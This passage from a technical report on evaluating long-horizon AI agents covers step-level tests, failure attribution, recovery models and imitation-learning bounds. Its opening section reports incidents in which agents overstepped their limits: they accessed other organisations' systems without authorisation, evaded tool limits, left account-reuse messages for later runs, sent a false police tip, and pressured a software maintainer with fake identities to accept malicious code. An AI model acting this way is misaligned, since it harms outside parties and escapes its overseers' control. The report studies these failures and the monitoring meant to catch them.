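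Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test.

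AISI identifies several causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

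Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. The 95% interval would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The messages persisted between runs because AISI could reset its own machines but not the public internet.

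An evaluator may not notice such side effects for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no further cases of similar severity.

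Ordinary web tasks carry the same risk. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on paid or protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

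In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a police department, which Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies as Philadelphia's. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

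AISI is introducing tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that monitoring a run in progress will be harder than reviewing a finished one. They cut each unsafe trajectory just after its first risky action and mixed these prefixes with harmless ones from safe runs. The best model scored 64 on this test, while the best model on complete runs scored 80. The two tests contained different proportions of unsafe cases, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

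### Turning failed runs into test cases

Developers cannot tell from a success rate which step to fix. To build ToolPRMBench, published in January 2026, Li and colleagues used both sampling methods to collect individual mistakes. The benchmark tests process reward models, which grade single actions so that an agent can choose the best of several candidates. Each of the 984 cases contains a history, a correct action, a wrong but plausible action and a description of the tools. The model has to pick the correct action, so guessing would score 50%.

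For the offline cases, Li and colleagues ran a fixed-prefix test and discarded every sampled action that meant the same as the reference action. They used each remaining action as a wrong answer and the reference action as the correct one.

For the online cases, the researchers ran full rollouts and kept only the failed ones. An annotator LLM then received the task, the trajectory, and either a reference solution or a list of milestones that the agent should have reached. It named the first wrong step, $t_{\text{err}}$, and wrote a corrected action, $\bar{a}$. The resulting test case combined the agent's own history, the correction and the original action:

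$$\left(\hat{h}_{t_{\text{err}}},\ \bar{a}_{t_{\text{err}}},\ \hat{a}_{t_{\text{err}}}\right)$$

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku then each judged whether the supposedly correct action was strictly better than the wrong one. Li and colleagues kept the cases where all three judged it better, dropped those where none did, and had people check some of the rest. People also reviewed a random sample of 100 cases that the models had verified, and agreed with 96% of them (95% interval about 90% to 98%).

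The vote did not check whether the annotator had found the first error. The models compared two actions after a given history, so they could approve a good correction even if the annotator had missed an earlier mistake. Li and colleagues also did not continue the tasks from the corrected actions to see whether the corrections led to success.

The scores vary widely between the four source benchmarks:

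| Source benchmark | Sampling | Cases | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ToolPRM-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Offline | 118 | 87.3% | 91.5% | 90.1% | 84.7% |
| ToolTalk | Offline | 86 | 82.5% | 93.0% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| BFCL | Online | 354 | 44.1% | 45.9% | 40.8% | 86.4% |
| ToolSandbox | Online | 429 | 83.7% | 70.0% | 75.3% | 70.0% |

Li and colleagues name BFCL and ToolSandbox as sources of online cases. The offline cases apparently came from GTA and ToolTalk. The counts by benchmark add up to 987, three more than the stated total.

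GPT-5 averages 85% on the two offline sets and 64% on the two online sets. The offline and online sets come from different benchmarks, so these averages cannot show whether mistakes from full rollouts are harder to recognise. GPT-5 does slightly better on ToolSandbox than on ToolTalk, and its scores on the two online sets differ by almost 40 points. A fair comparison would collect both kinds of mistake from the same tasks with the same model. BFCL and ToolSandbox would allow this if they supplied a reference action for every step.

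All three general models do worse than guessing on BFCL, which is strange because GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku had also voted on the labels. If they had answered the test as they voted, they would have got every unanimously approved case right. Li and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The wording may have contributed, since asking whether one action is better than another may encourage a yes, whereas the test asks for a choice between two actions. Many of the BFCL labels may also be debatable. ToolPRM-GRPO, a small model that Li and colleagues trained partly on BFCL and ToolSandbox cases, scores 86.4% on BFCL, so the labels follow a pattern that a model can learn, but they could still be wrong.

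There is some evidence that ToolPRMBench scores matter in practice. Li and colleagues used different graders to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL tasks. Graders with higher scores improved the agent more, and those that scored below 50% often made it worse.

Keeping only failed runs misrepresents how often an agent makes each kind of mistake. Suppose an agent clicks the wrong button in 50 runs and recovers in 45 of them. In 10 other runs, it pays the wrong person and never gets the money back. The failed runs contain five wrong clicks and ten wrong payments, so wrong payments look twice as common as wrong clicks when they are actually one-fifth as common. Keeping only failed runs is reasonable for studying fatal errors, but it cannot show how often the agent errs or how well it recovers.

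### Naming the step that caused the failure

An agent may have repaired the first wrong step in a failed run before making a different mistake that caused the failure. This could happen often, since the computer-using agents in Duan and colleagues' study resolved about half their errors. Researchers who study failure attribution therefore look for the step responsible for the outcome. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Researchers in this field use "step accuracy" for the share of failed runs in which a judge names exactly that step. This report uses "localisation accuracy" instead, to avoid confusion with the step accuracy of a fixed-prefix test.

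*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent LLM systems. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. The dataset is small, with 184 failed runs according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), and the agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model. *ReplayRCA* (October 2026) still describes the reported localisation accuracies on Who&When as low.

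Part of the difficulty is that people do not always agree on which error was critical, so a judge that disagrees with their labels is not necessarily wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators separately marked the critical error in each failed run, ignoring mistakes the agent later repaired. Their agreement was 0.91 for customer-service runs from tau2-bench and 0.67 for the longer programming runs of SWE-Bench Pro, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In 8% of the SWE-Bench Pro cases, no two annotators agreed on a usable label.

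Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor, avoids human judgement by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers took successful runs, inserted one controlled error into each and kept the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed trajectories from 26 benchmarks. The original runs succeeded, which is good reason to blame the inserted errors for the failures.

However, an inserted error can leave traces that a natural one does not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that judges trained on Who&When Pro's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, largely by detecting where the reasoning text of one agent, ALFAgent, stopped. Adding task-related reasoning after that point lowered the judges' scores by up to 99 points. The same audit examined AFTraj, a dataset that mixes inserted and natural errors. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall,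 but it scored higher on the inserted errors and lower on the natural ones, so changing the mix would change which method came out ahead.

The results on natural failures are more relevant to a developer debugging a real agent. A judge's answer is best treated as a suggestion about where to look.

### Correcting the step and running on

An evaluator can test such a suggestion by experiment. The method is to restore the environment to its state just before the suspected step, replace the action with a correct one and let the agent continue by itself. The evaluator repeats this many times and compares the success rate with that of runs that continue from the original action. For step $t$, the effect of the correction is

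$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid \hat{h}_t, \bar{a}_t) - P(\text{success} \mid \hat{h}_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

In both terms, the agent chooses every action after step $t$.

The comparison is necessary because one failed run does not show that failure was inevitable. Suppose the file-copying agent completes the task in 4 of 20 continuations from its faulty `cp` call, and in 14 of 20 if it changes directory instead. The correction raises the success rate by 50 points, with a 95% interval of about ±27 points, so the call clearly mattered. With only five runs in each group, one success in the first group and three in the second would give a difference of 40 points, but the interval of ±55 would be too wide to show whether the call mattered. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points can take about 190 runs in each group.

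*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser test. It counts a suspected step as responsible if at least one proposed correction turns the failure into a success when the task runs again. By this measure, 68% to 84% of the steps it flagged were responsible, depending on the benchmark. This figure does not measure how many responsible steps it missed. The test can also give a false positive when outcomes vary by chance. If an agent has a 20% chance of success whatever happens at the suspected step, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49% of the time. CausalFlow reduced this risk on three of its four benchmarks by running the corrected solutions with a deterministic procedure.

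A correction can also make a harmless step look like an error. An annotator who has seen the reference solution may write an action that uses information the agent did not have, such as the exact folder that holds the files. This would raise the success rate even if the agent's original choice was sensible. The corrected action should therefore use only information in the history up to that point.

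*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step from the agent's own policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes, so it needs no corrected action. This shows whether the agent was unlucky at that step. The method can't detect a mistake that the agent makes every time, because the new samples will contain the same mistake. The paper tests the method on synthetic cases with known causes.

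Several steps can pass the correct-and-rerun test in the same failed run. Suppose the copying agent reads the error message, gives up and tells the user that the backup is complete. Correcting the `cp` call would probably make the run succeed, but so would replacing the false report with another attempt. Under the usual definition, the `cp` call is at fault because it came first. A developer might get more from fixing the second mistake, since an agent that responds properly to error messages will recover from many different errors. *ReplayRCA* credits any diagnosis that leads to an effective intervention, whether or not it identifies the earliest cause.

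The success rates also do not show why the correction helped. Replacing an action changes the state of the environment, and it removes the mistake from the agent's history, where it might have led to further errors (self-conditioning). *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that attributing a failure to the agent's history requires running the agent with a different history.

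Editing the history can also test an explanation for misbehaviour. In its assessment of the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic considered whether Mythos 5 had attacked a real system because it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. This counts against the idea that a mistaken belief fully explains the behaviour, although the model may still have had some doubt that the setting was real.

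Checking every step of a 24-step run in this way takes 960 partial rollouts if each step gets 20 continuations with the correction and 20 without it. If a judge first narrows the search to three steps, the number falls to 120, but the responsible step must be among those three. The evaluator also needs an environment that can return to an intermediate state, which rules out most live websites. Even where a site allows it, each continuation could submit another form or make another payment.

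## Calculating what step accuracy implies for task success

Full rollouts are slow and can do damage, so evaluators would like to calculate task success from step accuracy instead. The calculation must assume what happens after a mistake, because a standard fixed-prefix test puts the correct action in the history before the next step, even when the agent chose a wrong one.

### Independent, fatal errors

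Suppose that every mistake ruins the task, and that the agent has the same chance $e$ of making one at each step, whatever came before. It then completes a task of $T$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^T$$

If the answer key accepts every valid action, an agent with 95% step accuracy has an $e$ of 0.05 and completes 36% of 20-step tasks and 8% of 50-step tasks. At 99% accuracy, it completes just under half of 69-step tasks. It would need 99.5% accuracy to complete 90% of 20-step tasks.

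The formula uses one error rate for all tasks. If an agent never errs on half of the tasks and has a 10% error rate per step on the rest, its average error rate is still 5%, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks rather than the 36% the formula predicts. On Mind2Web, a model from Deng and colleagues got 52.0% of steps right and matched at every step in 5.2% of tasks, while the formula predicts about 0.8% for tasks of average length. The test reset the history after every step, so the gap probably arose because tasks differed in difficulty and length.

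Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that $T$ counts too many steps. They discuss long texts written by language models, where each step is a token (a word or part of a word), and argue that correctness depends on a small number of decisive tokens. An agent's task may be similar. If only five of 20 steps can ruin the task, and the agent has a 5% chance of error at each of those five, it succeeds 77% of the time.

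A constant error rate also implies that the success rate halves at a fixed interval, which is 13.5 steps when $e$ is 0.05. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this idea to agents, measuring a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. Under this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord, who proposed the half-life, has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot determine whether it does. If each task has its own constant error rate, the hard tasks account for most of the early failures, so the average failure rate seems to decline even though the rate within each task is constant.

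An evaluator can check whether each task has a constant error rate per step, $e$, by comparing repeated runs with runs of a longer task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a $T$-step task both succeed with probability $(1-e)^{2T}$, as does one run of an equally difficult $2T$-step task. The comparison assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as those of a short one, and Zhao's experiments contradict this. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions of the task shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones.

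### Adding recovery

Many mistakes are not fatal. A simple model gives the agent two states, on course and off course. At each step, an agent that is on course goes off course with probability $e$, and an agent that is off course returns with probability $r$. If $p_t$ is the probability of being on course after $t$ steps, then

$$p_{t+1} = (1-e)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t)$$

In the long run, $p_t$ settles at $r/(e+r)$. With an error rate of 0.05 and a recovery rate of 0.5, the agent is on course about 91% of the time. These are the results for four agents with the same error rate of 0.05:

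| Recovery rate per step | On course after 20 steps | On course in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 68% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 91% | 91% |

All four would score 95% in a test on correct prefixes. Every item in such a test starts with the agent on course, so the test estimates $e$ but gives no information about $r$, which could have any value from 0 to 1.

Real agents don't seem to have a single recovery rate. An agent with a recovery rate of $r = 0.5$ per step would repair 97% of its errors within five steps. Duan and colleagues found that agents often recovered within a few steps, but never repaired about half of their errors. Some of these errors may have come too late in the run to repair, but others were probably beyond the agent's ability.

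A third state, in which the task is lost for good, fits this pattern better. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent eventually repairs an error and returns to the step where it went wrong. The probability $s$ of getting past one step then satisfies $s = (1-e) + e\,q\,s$, because after a repair the agent has to attempt the step again. Solving for $s$ and multiplying over $T$ steps gives

$$P(\text{success}) = \left(\frac{1-e}{1-eq}\right)^T$$

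An agent with 95% step accuracy would complete 36% of 20-step tasks if every error made the task fail. If it repaired 54.8% or 32.8% of its errors, the two rates from Duan and colleagues' study, it would complete 62% or 50%, respectively. This calculation allows unlimited time for repairs, so a step limit would lower the last two figures.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a more detailed model of this type, an absorbing Markov chain, to recorded agent runs. The chain has several intermediate states and two final ones, success and failure. Each transition between states has a fixed probability, and the evaluator can use these probabilities to calculate the chance that a run ends in success. To estimate them, the evaluator needs runs in which agents made mistakes and then carried on.

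Recovery can also depend on how the software describes the state to the model. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) compares a full and a compact description for the same 8-billion-parameter model. With the full description, all 40 runs on chains of 8 or 16 steps contained invalid actions, and only one succeeded. With the compact description, 21 runs contained invalid actions, and 12 of those succeeded. Runs with the compact description may also have contained fewer errors each, so better recovery may not explain the whole difference.

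An agent may fail to recover from an error even when its trajectory contains evidence of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate a recovery rate. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, according to the same paper. $T$ therefore depends partly on the agent, and the number of steps in a reference solution may greatly underestimate it.

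### A cost that grows with the square of the horizon

Research on imitation learning, in which programs learn to copy an expert, offers a worst-case limit that can be calculated without a recovery rate. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that this limit grows with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose each step has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step a car spends off the road. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's at step $t$, given the expert's history, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average over all $T$ steps. If only the expert's action counts as correct, $\varepsilon$ is one minus the step accuracy.

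Now let the learner drive by itself. Until it first departs from the expert's actions, it sees exactly what the expert would see. The chance that the first departure comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. In the worst case, the learner then pays the full cost at that step and at every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. The expected extra cost is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

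One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to go wrong and the other from the number of steps that a single error can spoil.

The quadratic growth can actually happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. When it receives the correct previous item, it errs with probability $\varepsilon$. When it receives its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes is

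$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The two-state model gives this result when the recovery rate equals the error rate $\varepsilon$, so a program that has gone wrong stays wrong until a second slip happens to correct it. With an error rate of 5% and 20 steps, the program makes an average of one mistake when it is given correct inputs and six when its inputs come from its own earlier outputs. In the second case, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of mistakes when $\varepsilon$ is very small.

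Unlike accumulated cost, a failed task counts as one failure whether the fatal mistake came early or late, so the same argument limits the probability of failure to at most $T\varepsilon$. An agent with a 2% error rate per step is therefore guaranteed at least 80% success on ten-step tasks. With a 5% error rate and 20 steps, the limit on failure is 100%, so the bound doesn't guarantee any success.

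Whole episodes give a better floor. An agent that follows the reference trajectory in a rollout receives the same histories as in the fixed-prefix test. The chance that it takes every reference action is therefore the same in both, namely

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t^* \mid h_t^*)$$

Apart from sampling error, rollout success cannot be lower than the share of test episodes in which every step matches. This holds whether or not step errors are independent and whether or not the agent can recover from them. It does require that the environment respond as it did in the recording, that the prompt present the history in the same form, and that the reference solution work. If so, the 5.2% that Deng and colleagues measured is a lower bound on their model's success rate on the same tasks. The true rate could be far higher, since the agent might also succeed by other routes or after repairing mistakes.

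### DAgger and later refinements

The quadratic limit applies to a learner that trains only on the expert's states. In 2011, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects labels on the learner's own states. It works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
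4. Add these labels to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

In the simplest version, the expert's answers in step 3 are only recorded, and the learner's own actions determine the next state. When the learner steers too close to the edge of the road, the new data shows how the expert would steer back.

The gain depends on how much damage a mistake does. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the learner's error rate on the states it reaches by itself, and let $u$ be the largest extra cost one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately. Ross and colleagues prove that the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon'$. If the expert can always get the car back on the road within two steps, $u$ is about 2 and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound then grows with $T^2$.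 After enough rounds, DAgger produces at least one policy with a bound of this form, plus a constant, provided that the available type of model can fit the expert's labels well.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) reports the effect in the racing game. A program that learned only from the expert's driving failed three or four times per lap, however much data it had. With the same number of labels, DAgger soon reduced failures to almost none.

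The limit $uT\varepsilon'$ applies to testing as well as training. To use it, an evaluator would run the agent, have an expert label every step, and calculate the error rate $\varepsilon'$ from the labels. If the agent handles its own mistakes badly, $\varepsilon'$ would be higher, but the agent's score on correct prefixes would not change.

A refinement from 2024 shows that learning from recorded demonstrations need not produce quadratic growth. It considers a learner that trains on complete trajectories with log loss, the usual objective for language models, which penalises low probabilities for the expert's actions. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the learner's expected shortfall is at most of the order of

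$$R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose among, and $R$ is the largest possible total cost of an attempt. The number of steps does not appear directly. It disappears altogether if $R$ is fixed, as it is when the only cost is failing the task, and if one policy serves for all steps, so that longer tasks do not enlarge the set of policies. If cost can build up at every step, $R$ grows with $T$ and the limit becomes linear. For an expert whose actions vary, the shortfall may shrink more slowly, with the square root of $n$.

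The result also assumes that the set of policies includes the expert's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot copy the expert everywhere, for example because a robot's body differs from a human's. Such a learner will make some mistakes, and it must interact with the environment to find out which ones hurt its performance most. A small phone agent that imitates a skilled person may be in the same position.

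### The GUI-Libra theorem

Yang and colleagues derived a limit specifically for agents that operate screens. Their theorem, in the GUI-Libra paper, combines the errors in a fixed-prefix test with the distribution shift between the test and a rollout:

$$J \;\ge\; 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $J$ | Probability that the agent completes the task in a rollout |
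| $H$ | Maximum number of steps |
| $M$ | Average probability that the agent takes the recorded action in the demonstrated states |
| $\eta$ | Average probability, in the same states, that it takes another valid action |
| $C$ | Largest ratio, over all steps and states, between how often the agent is in a state at a given step and how often that state occurs in the demonstrations |

The term in brackets is the true step error, meaning the average probability of an invalid action in the demonstrated states.

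The proof assumes that a task can fail only if the agent takes at least one invalid action. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each of the $H$ steps. The fixed-prefix test measures how often the agent takes invalid actions in the demonstrated states, but the rollout visits states in different proportions. No state is more than $C$ times as common in the rollout as in the demonstrations, so the probability of an invalid action at each step is at most $C$ times the average error rate in the test. Summing this bound over the $H$ steps gives the theorem.

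For a ten-step task with a true step error of 0.02, the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time if $C$ is 1, close to the 82% that the formula for independent errors gives. If $C$ is 3, the guarantee falls to 40%. The bound reaches zero at $C = 5$, so it guarantees nothing at that value or above. At $C = 10$, for example, it is −1.

### Checking the theorem's assumptions

An agent can fail a task without taking an invalid action, for example by taking a series of reasonable detours and running out of steps. In Yang and colleagues' tests on AndroidWorld, the agent had 20 steps and had to declare the task finished. An evaluator can account for detours by counting an action as valid only if it leaves enough steps to finish, but that makes $\eta$ harder to measure.

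More seriously, the theorem requires every state the agent can reach to occur in the demonstrations, because otherwise the ratio behind $C$ would have a zero denominator. Yang and colleagues include the agent's history in the state, so an invalid action leads to a state that no correct demonstration contains. Taken literally, the theorem covers only agents that never make a mistake before the last step. Defining the state more coarsely, for example as the current screen alone, weakens this restriction, but a wrong click can still open a page that no demonstrator visited.

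The value of $C$ is also a problem because the theorem compares the agent's states at one step with demonstration states pooled from all steps. Suppose that every demonstration has ten steps and that the state includes the history, so each state belongs to only one step. States from step 3 then make up a tenth of the pool. At step 3 of a rollout, the demonstrator is always in one of these states, so each is ten times as common at that step as in the pool. $C$ therefore equals $H$ even for the demonstrator, and no agent can have a lower value.

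The best guarantee is then $1 - H^2(1-M-\eta)$. With ten steps and an error of 0.02, this bound is −1, which is uninformative. A guarantee of 80% would require a true step error of 0.002. If demonstrations vary in length, late steps are rarer in the pool and $C$ can be even larger.

Comparing each step of the rollout with the same-numbered step of the demonstrations easily solves this second problem. The demonstrator's $C$ is then 1, and the rest of the proof still works, but the requirement about unseen states remains.

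A different argument avoids both problems. As long as the agent takes only recorded actions, it stays in states that the test covers. Counting only its first departure from the record gives $J \ge 1 - H(1-M)$, without $C$. The drawback is that $\eta$ disappears too. Even a valid alternative takes the agent to histories outside the test, where its error rate is unknown, so the bound must treat every departure as a possible failure.

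Yang and colleagues suggest that developers can limit $C$ by penalising large changes from a reference model during training. They measure the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every action the same probability. If the divergence is at most $\kappa$ in every state, and the rarest demonstrated state has probability $\rho$, then $C$ exceeds the reference model's value by at most $H\sqrt{2\kappa}/\rho$. With ten steps, a divergence of 0.01 and 1,000 equally common states, this bound allows an increase of about 1,400. The bound gives a reason to expect that smaller changes make the test more reliable, but it is much too loose to estimate task success.

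### Using the bounds

A low or negative bound is not evidence that an agent will fail. On a ten-step task with $C = 1$, the bound guarantees 80% success for an agent that has a step error of 2% and never recovers, and 50% for an agent that has a step error of 5% but repairs 90% of its mistakes. By the recovery formula, the first agent succeeds 82% of the time and the second succeeds 95% of the time, if the second has enough spare steps. Ranking agents by their bounds can therefore put them in the wrong order. The bounds also don't limit how high an agent's success rate can be, since an agent that repairs every mistake can always succeed.

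An evaluator also cannot calculate the GUI-Libra bound from fixed-prefix scores alone. To estimate $\eta$, someone has to judge the unrecorded actions. Estimating $C$ requires rollouts to find out which states the agent visits, and even then the state with the largest ratio may appear only once in the sample, or never. Off-policy evaluation uses the same ratios as importance weights, where they cause similar difficulties.

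Calculation is most useful when rollouts are very expensive and there is evidence that the error rate stays the same. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the success rate of single steps on a random subset before a full run. Its task is a puzzle with stacked disks, and the error rate barely changed as the number of disks grew. Even so, a system in which any error is fatal needs an error rate below seven in ten million to have an even chance of finishing a million steps.

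For short tasks, rollouts can provide a guarantee with fewer actions than step tests. Suppose an evaluator wants 95% confidence that an agent completes at least 80% of a set of ten-step tasks. With $C = 1$, the theorem requires a true step error of at most 2%, and establishing this takes about 150 independent test steps with no invalid actions. With $C = 10$, it takes about 1,500. Fourteen rollouts on randomly chosen tasks, all successful, support the same claim with about 140 actions, and the evaluator does not need to know $C$ or $\eta$.

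## Measuring how earlier errors affect later steps

To predict how an agent will do on long tasks, an evaluator needs to know whether one mistake makes the next more likely. Ordinary rollouts can't show this, because a hard task causes both early and late mistakes. Prefixes allow a controlled experiment. The evaluator keeps the task and step the same, prepares several histories that differ only in the number or kind of errors, and compares the agent's accuracy at the next step.

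Let $A_t(q)$ be the accuracy at step $t$ when a share $q$ of the earlier answers in the history is wrong, and let $A_1$ be the accuracy at the first step. If all steps are equally hard, the decline has two parts:

$$A_1 - A_t(q) = \big[A_1 - A_t(0)\big] + \big[A_t(0) - A_t(q)\big]$$

An agent's history affects its later steps in two ways. A longer history has an effect even when it contains no errors, and the errors in a history have their own effect. Researchers call it self-conditioning when a model makes more errors because its history contains its own earlier ones.

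### A running sum with inserted errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) presents a task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is "alarm", worth 88, and the second is "coach", worth −31, the total is 88 after the first turn and 57 after the second.

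All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns, so accuracy on single turns was falling as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at turn 1. This drop is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

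Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as the share of errors in the history increased. This may be because larger models are better at continuing patterns in their input, including patterns of wrong answers.

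The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh, since the software deleted their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning did not refer to previous answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

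Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Large models that answered directly could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, with at least 80% accuracy.

Two other remedies had mixed results. Telling models to recheck the previous total helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Trimming the history to the most recent turns worked better. The fewer turns Gemma3-12B was given, the longer it kept the sum right. Trimming suits a running sum because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. In a task that depends on earlier details, such as booking flights within a customer's budget, an agent might lose information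 it still needs.

A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so one error does not make every later turn count as wrong. This scoring rule needs care when errors are inserted because, taken literally, it penalises a model that notices a wrong total and reports the true one.

### An old error carried forward

An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 400 records one at a time, without reasoning. For each record, the model had to write how many it had received so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If it had seen the code before, it had to say so instead. The model's answers stayed in its history, and Serval scored each part separately.

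Over 20 runs, the chance of a first mistake in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% per step afterwards. Errors in copying and adding stayed roughly level, and the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. A single score for the whole answer would not have shown these differences.

Serval then changed one count in the history to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and did not correct it. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

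In both studies, a model answering without reasoning depended heavily on the answers in its history, but the measured effects differed. In the running-sum task, wrong answers led to new mistakes. In Serval's task, the model kept adding one correctly to a number that was already wrong, so every later count would have been correct under Sinha and colleagues' rule. An evaluator who checks only the final number cannot tell whether an agent made one mistake or many.

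Self-conditioning does not seem to explain all of the late errors in recognising duplicates. Errors still became more common later in the run when Serval counted only steps with an error-free history, although this comparison is based on only ten late errors across two machines. Some duplicates also came 150 or 300 records after the original, which could only happen late in a run.

Extra text can also cause errors. When Serval put an irrelevant passage before each message, the model lost count in all 20 runs. The added text made the prompt only 14% longer at step 100, and the model had counted correctly with much longer prompts near the end of the ordinary runs. The position of the text may therefore matter more than the total length. To isolate the effect of earlier errors, an evaluator should compare them with neutral text of the same length in the same place.

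### Tests on more realistic tasks

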